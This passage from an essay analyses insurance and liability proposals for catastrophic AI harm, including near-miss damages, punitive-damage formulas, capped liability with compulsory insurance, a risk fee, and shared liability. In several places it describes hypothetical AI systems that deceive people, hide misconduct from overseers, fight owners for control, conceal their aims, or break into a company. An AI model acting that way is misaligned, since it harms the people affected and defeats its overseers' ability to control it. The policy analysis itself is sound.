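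Passing this test means only that a developer could pay about as much as insurers could. If Anthropic caused $500 billion of harm while it still had all $131 billion, plus $20 billion of insurance, the two together would cover 30% of the harm. The victims might also have to share the company's money with its suppliers, from whom it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to thezvi. If the suppliers claimed all of that and ranked equally with the victims, the victims would get only about $50 billion of the $131 billion. The suppliers could sell the computing power to someone else, so their real claim would be smaller.

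Still, a company with $131 billion to lose would have a reason to take the $50 million precaution from the earlier example, which pays for itself once a firm has $100 billion at stake. This supports Trout's view that limited wealth is not the main problem. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't run their companies much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. I find that plausible, though wealth would matter for a more expensive precaution or a larger disaster.

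### Why AI is hard to insure

Like nuclear insurers in the 1950s, an insurer of frontier developers would have only a handful of customers and no catastrophe on record. Suppose five developers had each operated for four years without a catastrophe. We would expect that record if each developer's yearly chance of a catastrophe were almost zero, but it would also occur about one time in twenty if the chance were 14%. The fair premium for a $2 billion policy could therefore be anything from almost nothing to $280 million a year.

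More years of experience would narrow that range if the technology stayed the same, but developers may replace a model before its first policy expires. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that some insurers deal with this by listing particular models in the policy and covering them only for the use the customer described. Others exclude any system whose workings the customer cannot explain. Anthropic concedes in its filing that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", so an insurer could try to apply that exclusion to almost any modern AI model.

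Correlated losses, in which one cause hits many policyholders at once, would be a problem even if insurers knew the odds exactly. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI error.

- If the errors are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $130 million.
- If every firm uses the same model and one flaw would hit them all together, the insurer still pays $100 million a year on average. But it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other one.

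In the second case, the insurer needs $10 billion available from the first year. If investors want 5% a year for tying up that money, the premiums have to bring in $600 million a year, six times the expected claims. Many customers would refuse to pay that, and the insurer might not offer the cover.

Something like this happened with ordinary software in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout gives estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion for the insured losses. Insurers could absorb that, partly because most of the computers were soon working again. If a flaw led a widely used model to leak or destroy its customers' data, the damage would be harder to undo.

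Liability insurers also have to predict what courts will do. Trout notes that the American market for liability insurance virtually collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s, and that one lesson scholars drew was that insurers need the law to be stable or change slowly. Insurers of AI developers don't yet have that stability, because courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

### What insurers sell in 2026

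Most insurance against AI losses is unintentional. If a business policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it, the insurer may have to pay when the customer's AI system causes harm. The industry calls this silent cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

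Insurers have begun preparing to withdraw liability cover for generative AI. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year and is considering more for AI agents. Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. That number overstates how much cover has disappeared, because one insurer can file many exclusions and need not use any of them. AIG and Chubb, two of the largest insurers, can use Verisk's exclusions, but AIG said this is because it adopts the standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited.

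These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. If an accountant's insurer won't pay for a chatbot's mistakes, the accountant has a reason to ask the developer to promise to pay for them. That would put the cost on the company best able to reduce the mistakes, but few accountants have enough bargaining power to get OpenAI to agree. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to buy cover elsewhere.

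Developers hold ordinary liability and cyber policies. Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the harm AI has caused so far, such as invented answers and copyright violations. He thinks these policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer could therefore refuse to pay for much of the damage from the hypothetical attack on hospitals and banks, even if a court held the developer liable.

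Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but the amounts they cover are small. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks when the Financial Times investigated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

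| | Amount | Share of a $500 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's policy for AI errors | Up to $50 million | 0.01% |
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks | About $300 million | 0.06% |
| Most cover that any company holds | Up to $20 billion | 4% |
| Surplus of all American property and casualty insurers | $1.1 trillion | 220%, if they had no other customers |

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a frontier AI developer a few hundred million dollars of coverage for catastrophic risks, at a yearly premium of 6–10% of the policy limit. He expects almost no coverage to be available much above $500 million. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18–30 million a year, as if the insurer expected to pay the full limit once every 10 to 17 years. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit.

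Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, two specialists connected with the insurance marketplace Lloyd's of London, hope to sell more AI coverage. The latter employs Trout, and its co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic. Underwriters of AI policies often run simulations to estimate how likely a system is to make mistakes. The Journal calls these simulations a de facto audit.

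Such an audit could be useful even if the policy is small, but an insurer has a financial reason to test only for losses it would have to pay. An insurer that sells a $50 million policy covering wrong answers has little reason to test whether the model could help somebody build a biological weapon. The Journal reports that insurers sell these policies to major AI companies partly as a way to reassure regulators and investors. Regulators and investors could easily take a test for wrong answers as evidence about whether the model could help build a weapon.

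Anthropic has warned investors in its share-offering documents, quoted by National Law Review, that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It adds that it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on commercially reasonable terms, or at all.

Companies selling shares have a legal reason to mention every risk they can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, a finance professor, who points out that such long lists are common. So the statement by itself is weak evidence about insurance capacity, though it is consistent with what insurers say. It may matter more in court, because a developer that has warned investors about catastrophic harm will find it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it.

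### Can insurers act as private regulators?

An insurer with a small share of the risk could still improve safety if it knew which precautions work and insisted on them. Trout traces much of the case for this to *Outsourcing Regulation*, a 2012 article by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue. They compare insurers with regulators, because both have to estimate how often harm will occur and decide which precautions are worth having. An insurer can inspect customers, demand safeguards, and reject a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms. Some insurers have improved safety for many people besides their own customers. American car insurers funded an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

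Insurers have reasons to reduce risk, even though risk is why people buy insurance. Once an insurer has collected the year's premium, every accident it prevents adds to its profit. Lower risk also lets it charge less and win customers from competitors. Large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that competition weakens these incentives. Suppose an insurer could spend $8 million developing a safety test that would cut a customer's expected claims from $10 million to $5 million a year for ten years. The test would save $50 million in total. But after the first year, a rival could offer the safer customer a premium of $5 million without having paid for the test. The first insurer would keep only the first year's $5 million in savings and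 lose $3 million overall, so it would not develop the test.

An insurer can also cut its costs by making customers harder to sue. Trout cites research that insurers teach employers more about avoiding discrimination lawsuits than about avoiding discrimination. Other research found that insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct. But a study of American drivers found that those who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. These drivers had volunteered and were already safer than average, so the effect on reckless drivers might be smaller, or it might be larger because they have more to improve.

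Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm and that specialised insurers can be good at it, but they disagree with Ben-Shahar and Logue about how often this happens. More examples won't settle the disagreement, because each side can choose ones that suit it, as Trout admits he has done. Insurance makes the insured safer only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that the insurance creates. Few studies can measure both, and even the Michigan fuel-tank study had no uninsured owners to compare with the insured ones.

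### When it is likely to work

Trout tries to work out which conditions favour insurers. The first is that a few large customers buy big policies. One detailed inspection of a large company costs much less than thousands of small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. There are only a few frontier developers, which helps, but Munich Re's $50 million limit is well below that threshold.

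The policy also has to name catastrophic risks explicitly. Insurers usually enter a new market with small policies that have many exclusions, then learn about the risk from claims. That is reasonable for risks such as chatbots inventing refund policies, but it cannot work for catastrophes, because the first claim would come after the disaster that the insurer was supposed to prevent. Trout expects insurers to study such risks in advance only if they stand to lose a lot of money from them.

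Most of the prominent success stories involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. A mutual that pays for safety research keeps more of the benefit than an insurer whose customers may leave. Members can also put pressure on each other, as American reactor owners do. Trout therefore wants frontier developers to form a mutual that covers only catastrophic risks, with policies of $2 billion or more. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurers form a pool. He thinks neither is likely to happen unless a law requires developers to buy the cover.

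I am less sure that a mutual would suit AI. If the founders of several AI companies ran it, they might bring the same optimism that an outside insurer is supposed to correct. Borrowing their engineers, as Trout suggests, could improve the mutual's technical knowledge but also make this problem worse. Reactor owners became so strict with each other only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Trout would not let developers meet the requirement through a captive (a subsidiary that insures only its parent company) or by setting money aside, as OpenAI has considered doing with investors' funds. Setting money aside would avoid moral hazard, but under either arrangement nobody outside the company would have a financial reason to question its view of the risk.

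Clear, strict liability is the condition that AI insurance seems furthest from meeting. Under negligence, courts often judge a company against the usual practice in its industry. If one insurer covers every frontier developer and all of them run the same weak safety tests, they will probably escape liability because each is doing what the others do. If the insurer then pays for a better test and only some developers adopt it, a court may find the rest negligent, and the insurer would have to pay for their liability. It would be better off leaving the old test in place. Trout, who favours a single specialised insurer, raises this problem himself. Such an insurer could hold safety back under the negligence rules that still govern much of American law on AI. He thinks an insurer might still raise standards if the risk were very high or unpredictable.

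Insurers handle some kinds of harm badly under any liability rule. One is illness that appears decades after exposure, as with asbestos, when the careless company may no longer exist. Another is crime, because criminals adapt to the precautions insurers require. Both problems would affect insurance for AI misuse.

Insurance might also influence executives personally through directors-and-officers policies, which protect them when somebody sues them over their decisions. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to pay under such a policy because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. Executives might then take reported problems more seriously. They might instead discourage staff from reporting problems, unless ignoring a danger also put their cover at risk.

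### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures, is the closest existing test of how insurers might handle AI. The technology changes quickly, attackers adapt, and one flaw can affect thousands of customers.

Cyber insurance has mostly been profitable. Trout measures this by the loss ratio, claims divided by premiums, which insurers usually want to be 40–60%. In 2017, the computer worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $3 billion of insured losses worldwide, yet American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of only 32.4%. Trout concludes that they had priced the risk of catastrophe fairly well.

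That conclusion gives cyber insurers too much credit, because much of the loss fell on other insurers. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property policies. The property insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which their policies excluded, and the dispute took years. NotPetya hurt insurers that had not meant to cover hacking, and insurers now worry about the same kind of silent cover for AI.

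Cyber insurers' loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, when criminals took advantage of people who had begun working from home on badly protected computers. Premiums and loss ratios have since returned to about their earlier levels. Insurers failed to foresee this change in criminals' behavior, but they were able to correct their prices within a few years because the losses were frequent and none was large enough to ruin them.

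None of this shows that insurers' customers became safer, because an insurer can make money from careless customers if its premiums are high enough. There is some evidence of improvement, since many insurers now refuse to cover a company unless its staff log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. This precaution is cheap and sensible, but many companies might have adopted it anyway.

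Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance for lessons about AI, are more pessimistic. As Trout describes their 2025 paper, insurers struggled to tell which companies had good security, so they relied on easy measures such as size and industry. After an attack, they also hired lawyers who kept damaging findings about security failures confidential. This reduced the customer's legal risk but made it harder for everyone else to learn from the attack.

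Trout replies that even crude prices are useful, because a premium that rises with the scale of a company's operations discourages dangerous activity. That could help if competition is pushing developers to release too much too soon. But as in Shavell's model, such a premium gives a developer no reason to make each AI model safer, and full cover could make the developer less careful.

The largest cyber losses remain mostly uninsured. Trout lists one estimate that a once-in-250-years bad year would cost American insurers $30 billion, and another that a major attack would do $1.1 trillion of economic damage to the United States over five years. These estimates describe different events, so the insured share can't be calculated from them. But most cyber policies have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, which is partly why the business is profitable. Cyber insurers have shown that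 they can survive ordinary bad years, but their customers and the public bear most of the risk of a much worse one.

### What does a refusal to insure tell us?

Insurers' refusal to cover a technology may be a sign that it is dangerous. The best evidence for this comes from nuclear power. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from insurance premiums that insurers seemed to expect a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. An official report had estimated once in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer to the truth.

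That result is impressive, but it doesn't only reflect the insurers' judgment of the risk. The 1981 study came two years after Three Mile Island, so the premiums may already have reflected that accident. Premiums also cover more than expected claims, which makes insurers look more pessimistic than they are.

However, cheap insurance does not prove that something is safe, and insurers may refuse to cover something for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it is. Before September 2001, for example, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks, the price of each dollar of cover at O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold. The danger to the airport was never zero, and it is unlikely to have grown that much in a few months. Insurers had become aware of a risk they had overlooked, and they had less money left to cover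 it.

An insurer's refusal to cover a technology is weaker evidence of danger if insurers often refuse safe technologies too. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and insurers would refuse to cover 90% of dangerous new technologies and 80% of safe ones, because neither kind has a loss record. A refusal then raises the probability of danger only from 50% to 53%. Suppose instead that insurers already cover several developers and, after inspecting another that is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, turn it away. If they would turn away 90% of dangerous developers but only 30% of safe ones, the refusal raises the probability of danger from 50% to 75%.

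Insurers now mostly refuse AI risks regardless of how careful the developer is. Nobody sells any developer billions of dollars of AI cover, and a broad exclusion for generative AI applies to a harmless translation tool as much as to a system that could attack a power grid. Insurers' reluctance tells us little about how dangerous AI is, because correlated losses and unsettled law, among other reasons, would justify holding back even if catastrophic accidents were very unlikely. But without this cover, no premium gives developers a reason to prevent the worst accidents.

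As with the Soviet reactors, an insurer's refusal directly affects safety only if the law requires insurance. At present, a frontier developer that can't find cover can release its model anyway. If the law required $2 billion of catastrophe cover and nobody would sell it, the developer would have to shut down. Trout says that stopping AI development this way would be a "pyrrhic victory". People who think developers should have to show that their systems are safe may consider that result reasonable, but a refusal alone wouldn't justify it, since insurers might turn down a safe system too. In 1957, Congress dealt with the same problem for nuclear power by promising public money, and some people in the AI industry are already asking for something similar.

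## Proposals for harms too large to pay after the event

A government promise to pay for the worst AI accidents would help any surviving victims, but it would not make developers more careful. Several lawyers and economists have therefore looked for ways to charge developers for a catastrophe that nobody could pay for afterwards. Their proposals would collect the money through premiums and fees, from a developer's competitors, after smaller accidents, or before anything has gone wrong.

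### Damages for near misses

The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Foom Liability* that developers should pay extra for accidents that look like the beginning of a catastrophe. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Many unusual things have to go wrong at once for this to happen, so Hanson thinks there should be many more cases in which only some of them do, such as a system trying to hide its plans and failing. If developers had to pay heavily for those accidents, they would work to prevent them, which should also make the worst case less likely.

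Under his rule, developers would be strictly liable, would have to carry insurance, and would owe

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

Here *D* is the damages, *H* is the harm the victims suffered, *M* is a fixed sum of money, and *F* is a number above 1. Lawmakers would choose *M* and *F*. *N* is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, it acted as an agent, it had a wide range of tasks, it deceived people intentionally, its values had changed greatly, it fought its owners for control of itself, it stole other people's property, and its owners monitored it negligently.

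Hanson does not set values for *M* and *F*. Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 3, and a model breaks into a company and does $2 million of damage. If three of the conditions are met, the developer owes $3 million × 27, or $81 million. If four are met it owes $243 million, and if all eight are met it owes almost $20 billion. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably meet at least three, because OpenAI's models acted as agents, could do many kinds of tasks and took data that did not belong to OpenAI. With these numbers, a finding that OpenAI also monitored the models negligently would add $162 million to the $81 million owed for those three.

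The main attraction of this formula is that a court could apply it without estimating the probability of human extinction. But lawmakers would need some idea of that probability to choose *M* and *F*. If *F* were 10 instead of 3, the same break-in would cost $3 billion with three conditions and $30 billion with four. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who fears this kind of disaster, said that if countries enforced the rule worldwide, he "could see it actually helping".

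Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the belief that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He would estimate that harm directly and add it to the bill for smaller accidents. His formula for one victim's punitive damages, from *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is

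*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*)

*N* is now a sum of money, the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. *CP* is the victim's own compensatory damages, and *CT* is the total compensatory damages expected for all victims of the system whom the developer can compensate. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the victim's injury is related to the catastrophe. *EP* is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of this injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. *EA* is the average of these values for all the injuries.

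Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces participants and hides this from its overseers. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury decides that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so *N* is $2 billion. Each participant receives a hundredth of that, or $20 million, on top of the $100,000.

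Now suppose that the deception harmed only half of the participants, and a dose the system miscalculated harmed the other half. If *EP* is 1 for deception and 0.2 for miscalculation, the deceived participants receive about $33 million each and the others about $7 million each. The developer still pays $2 billion, but it has more reason to work on preventing deception, which could lead to something worse.

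Awards this large could tempt people to get hurt. Hanson later added that much of the money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the victims, which would solve the problem without reducing what the developer pays.

### Are there enough near misses?

The firm from the earlier examples has $10 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. If it did, a court could collect $10 billion, leaving $490 billion unpaid. The expected unpaid harm is $490 million a year, which Weil's punitive damages would have to recover from near misses.

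| Near misses for each catastrophe | Yearly chance of a near miss | Punitive damages for each | Can the firm pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | $49 billion | No |
| 49 | About 1 in 20 | $10 billion | Only by giving up everything it owns |
| 100 | 1 in 10 | $4.9 billion | Yes |

Suppose the firm's $50 million precaution halves the chance of a near miss as well as the chance of the catastrophe. If there are 100 near misses for each catastrophe, the precaution saves the firm $245 million a year in punitive damages and $5 million in expected losses from the catastrophe itself. The $250 million total equals society's gain, so the firm has the right incentive despite its limited wealth.

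A firm with only $10 billion cannot pay a $49 billion award, but a 1 in 100 chance of losing everything still threatens it much more than a 1 in 1,000 chance. This raises the precaution's value to the firm from $5 million to about $55 million a year, just enough to cover its cost. An award that nobody can collect in full may therefore do some good. The firm would still turn down an equally effective precaution that cost $60 million, though society would gain four times its cost.

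Nobody knows how many near misses to expect. Hanson's reasoning is plausible for a system that misbehaves clumsily, but a system capable enough to conceal its aims might cause no trouble until nobody could stop it. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if near misses are rare, or if developers believe they are. He sees no strong reason to think they will be rare, but he has no strong evidence that they will be common. Mandatory insurance would help if the developer wrongly ruled out near misses and its insurer did not, but it would not help if both correctly expected none.

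A developer might also reduce the number of near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. For example, it could train its model not to deceive people in drug trials, but never find out why the model deceives people at all. Weil recognises this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would therefore put heavy weight on the *EP* term. His formula also offers some protection, because *N* does not shrink when there are fewer accidents. If the firm halved its near misses but not the risk of catastrophe, the punitive damages for each near miss would double to $9.8 billion, and its expected bill would stay at $490 million a year.

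This protection fails if the firm suppresses nearly all the warnings. Suppose it prevents nine in ten near misses but the catastrophe remains as likely as before. The firm should now pay $49 billion for each remaining near miss, but it can lose only $10 billion, so its expected punitive damages fall to $100 million a year. The firm saves $390 million a year, while everyone else loses most of the warnings.

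### What a court could award

American courts could not award punitive damages this way under current law. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which a careless developer would usually lack, and Weil says there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Courts could make developers strictly liable by treating advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, but he sees no similar way for them to relax the rules on punitive damages for AI alone. A judge who dropped the malice requirement would also drop it for careless drivers and shopkeepers. Weil therefore thinks legislation is more likely to succeed. Legislation would also let developers know what they could be liable for before the first accident, which matters if AI improves faster than lawsuits proceed.

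However, the Constitution limits punitive damages even when a statute authorizes them. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, the Supreme Court said that punitive damages well above nine times the compensation would rarely satisfy due process. The punitive damages in Weil's drug trial are 200 times the compensation. If each of the example firm's near misses did $50 million of harm, punitive damages of nine times that would be $450 million. With one near miss every ten years, the firm would pay an average of $45 million a year, less than a tenth of the $490 million. Weil notes that some precedents support higher multiples, but a developer facing a $4.9 billion award would appeal.

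The jury would also have to estimate *N*. Weil suggests that expert evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if it could. For example, a 10% chance of being able to cause $500 billion of harm and a 1% chance of doing so if able would add $500 million to *N*. The total would be a minimum, because the experts are bound to miss some possibilities.

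Weil argues that a jury is better placed to do this than a regulator, because it has seen how the system failed. But he says that *N* should be what a reasonable developer would have estimated before the failure. The jury may therefore use the accident to choose which dangers to examine, but not to raise its estimate of their probability. That rule is fair to developers, but it takes away much of the jury's advantage.

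In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects the resulting estimates to vary so much that developers may save more by spending on lawyers than on safety. The concern is reasonable, because a lawyer who persuaded the jury that the yearly risk was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would save the example firm about $4.4 billion on a single near miss. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies at least implicitly on some estimate of its size. That is true, but under this proposal an estimate ten times too high also makes a company's bill ten times too high, which would not happen under every policy.

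### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

Trout would rather adapt the nuclear liability system. Developers alone would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute could define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or the target, such as critical infrastructure. Developers would lose most of their defences, though they could still argue that a claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Their liability would be capped well above what they could pay themselves, and they would have to insure up to the cap.

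The insurance is partly a remedy for what economists call the winner's curse. If several companies estimate the same uncertain risk, the one with the lowest estimate will probably spend the least on safety and release its models first. The most successful developer may therefore be the one that underestimates the risk the most. A premium set by an outsider would make this mistake more expensive.

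Trout would make only developers liable because, according to research he cites, they can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and users can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous. But some users could still take cheap precautions. If a power company gave an AI agent control of the grid without a manual override, Trout's proposal would free the company from compensating its customers for a resulting blackout.

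Weil objects that the nuclear system makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He argues that regulators know how to make reactors safe, so they can prevent the accidents that operators have too little reason to prevent when their liability is capped. Because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, he wants developers or their insurers to bear the cost of even the worst accidents.

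For the example firm, the amount of insurance matters more than the cap. If the firm had $200 billion of cover and its insurer could observe the $50 million precaution, taking the precaution would lower the premium by $100 million a year, so the firm would take it. With $20 billion of cover, about the most that any company seems to hold, the saving would be only $10 million a year.

Trout relies more on insurers' safety work than on the premiums they would charge. Insurers would have to pool their money to cover such large losses, so, like the nuclear pool, they could fund safety research and require inspections without losing customers to rivals. Strict liability would also remove a single insurer's reason to withhold a better safety test. The scheme could therefore improve safety even if the policy were too small for its price to matter, provided the insurer had enough money at stake to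 do that work.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a liability cap as a reward for developers that volunteer to have a federal body certify their safety practices. The cap would give developers a reason to document what they do, but it would also reduce their liability whether or not the practices worked. The paper itself cites research that Japan's nuclear companies overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" before Fukushima while following formal procedures.

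### A fee for risks nobody can insure

Trout wants the government to act as the insurer for harm too large for insurers to pay. Anyone training an AI model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run, which would rise with "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. The fee does not depend on a lawsuit, so it would work even for extinction. Trout accepts that it is in effect a tax on risk.

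A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in regular surveys how likely they are. Developers have an incentive to give low estimates. Trout proposes countering this with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. They earn more if their answer is more common than people predicted.

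Suppose respondents predict that 15% of them will put the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000, and 30% do. Those who gave that answer get a bonus, because it was twice as common as predicted. If respondents predict that 40% will say 1 in 100,000 and only 20% do, those who gave that answer get a penalty. The method works because people usually take their own view as some evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 should therefore expect that answer to be more common than others predict, and scores best by giving it, as long as most other people are honest too.

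As safeguards, Trout proposes that most respondents be independent experts and that the government fine companies for coordinating their answers. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's own fee. A developer then could not lower its fee by hiding the risk, though it could raise its competitors' fees by reporting the risk honestly.

These measures might make the answers honest, but not necessarily accurate. If most experts share a mistake, the survey will reward them for it. Nobody can check a 1 in 1,000 estimate against a record of catastrophes, either. Trout says the method needs more testing.

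The fee also might not reward care. Trout criticises the old American nuclear indemnity fees for depending only on a reactor's power output, which gave operators no reason to be careful once they had built it. A fee that depends only on effective compute has the same fault. His sample survey question is how likely a disaster is for an AI "trained on compute x", with no mention of safety measures. The example firm would pay the same fee with or without its $50 million precaution. If the government also covered its liability, the firm would drop the $4 million precaution that it would take without insurance. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover each developer separately. Trout may intend that, since he also mentions individual fees.

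The money could also pay for safety research, which helps every developer, so each would rather let the others fund it. Trout wants the government to add to developers' contributions under a rule called quadratic financing, which favours projects with many supporters. The total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that receives $4 million from one developer gets nothing extra, but one that receives $1 million from each of four developers ends up with $16 million. This makes sense if a project with several paying supporters is useful to the whole industry, which seems a reasonable assumption unless the supporters have secretly agreed to fund one another's projects.

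### Making competitors pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that all frontier developers jointly pay any damages that one of them cannot. The idea comes from the funds through which American insurers pay a failed insurer's customers. Each company's share would depend on its risk, judged by measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

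Suppose the example firm has four competitors with $100 billion each. After a $500 billion accident, the firm pays its $10 billion and the competitors owe the other $490 billion. They have only $400 billion, so the victims receive $410 billion and all five companies go bankrupt. This is much better for the victims than receiving only the firm's $10 billion, but it is unfair to any competitor that did everything right.

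The firm has no more reason to be careful than before, because it still cannot lose more than $10 billion. Any improvement has to come from the competitors. The $50 million precaution would reduce their combined expected loss by $200 million a year, so together they would gain by making the firm take it, or even by paying for it. But each would save only $50 million, which is what the precaution costs, so none would gain by paying for it alone, and each would prefer to leave it to the others.

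American reactor owners overcame this problem and put strong pressure on careless operators. AI developers may find it harder, because they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. A company can hardly judge whether a rival's training is safe without learning how the rival trains its models. Friedman suggests independent audits and an exemption from antitrust law, which would help. He also expects companies to share safety tools more willingly if they might have to pay for one another's accidents.

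Friedman considers the objection that a firm will take more risks if its competitors pay for part of the damage. His simplest answer is to charge the competitors only after the responsible firm has lost everything. He hesitates, though, because a failing developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less careful company might buy its technology. One alternative he offers is to charge the competitors earlier but treat their money as a loan. He also points out that firms already take risks at other people's expense when they cannot pay for the harm. Under his proposal, that expense would fall on competitors, who can do more about the risk than the public can.

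That reply is convincing for accidents the industry can afford to pay for. But Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and a pandemic of that size would bankrupt these five companies many times over. Replying to a similar suggestion, Weil said that joint liability does nothing if no one is alive to sue, and that otherwise it raises the largest harm defendants can pay for by less than a factor of ten. Friedman acknowledges that his rule also depends on a court first finding one developer liable.

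### Paying before anyone is hurt

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that if an accident would kill everyone, developers should pay for the risk in advance. He considers it a form of theft to risk other people's lives without being able to pay for them. Planes fly over people's houses with a tiny chance of crashing into them, and in principle airlines could offer residents a little money for that risk. If the risk is small and the flight valuable, both sides gain. He thinks AI developers should likewise pay every person whose life they endanger, and stop if they can't afford to.

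Under this rule, the developer in Weil's example, who has a one in a million chance of destroying the world, would owe $10 per person, or $80 billion in total. A very rich company might pay that. A developer with a one in a thousand chance would owe $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion, which no company could pay. Soares thinks the real risk is large, so his rule would in practice stop the companies now developing advanced AI.

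The size of the payments depends almost entirely on who sets the probability. One critic used a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, an estimate from people with a good forecasting record. He valued the world at 20 years of its output, spread the payments over 77 years, and arrived at about $100 billion a year for the whole industry. At 10%, which Soares says most people working on the problem would accept as a minimum, the bill would be about $2.6 trillion a year.

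Soares mentions betting markets as a possible way to set the probability of extinction. But nobody could collect a winning bet on extinction, so people who believed in the danger would have little reason to bet on it, and the price would probably be too low. If officials chose the probability instead, companies and their opponents would both have strong reasons to influence them.

Benefits are also hard to account for. Soares would let a developer pay partly with a share of what its technology earns. The same critic imagined a company that planned to keep 10% of the universe's resources and leave humanity the rest. If it offered to keep 9% instead, the extra 1% for humanity would be worth far more than $100 billion, so the company would have paid in full without spending any money or making anything safer. But if benefits did not count, the rule could forbid a project with a 0.38% chance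 of disaster and a 99% chance of making everyone's life wonderful.

Soares agrees that his proposal is incomplete. He had himself asked how much credit a developer deserves if someone more careful would have produced the same benefits a little later. He says he is arguing a point of principle, that charging for this risk is fair even on free-market assumptions. He doesn't expect the world to adopt such a charge, and in practice he wants governments to enforce a global halt to advanced AI development.

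Some people would also refuse to accept a risk of death at any price, so a payment to everyone could not be a purely voluntary trade. A government would have to set one price and impose the risk on those who objected, which would make the scheme very similar to Trout's fee. A developer has the same reason to be careful whether it pays the public or funds safety research, but only the research could also reduce the danger.

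### How much should depend on tort law?

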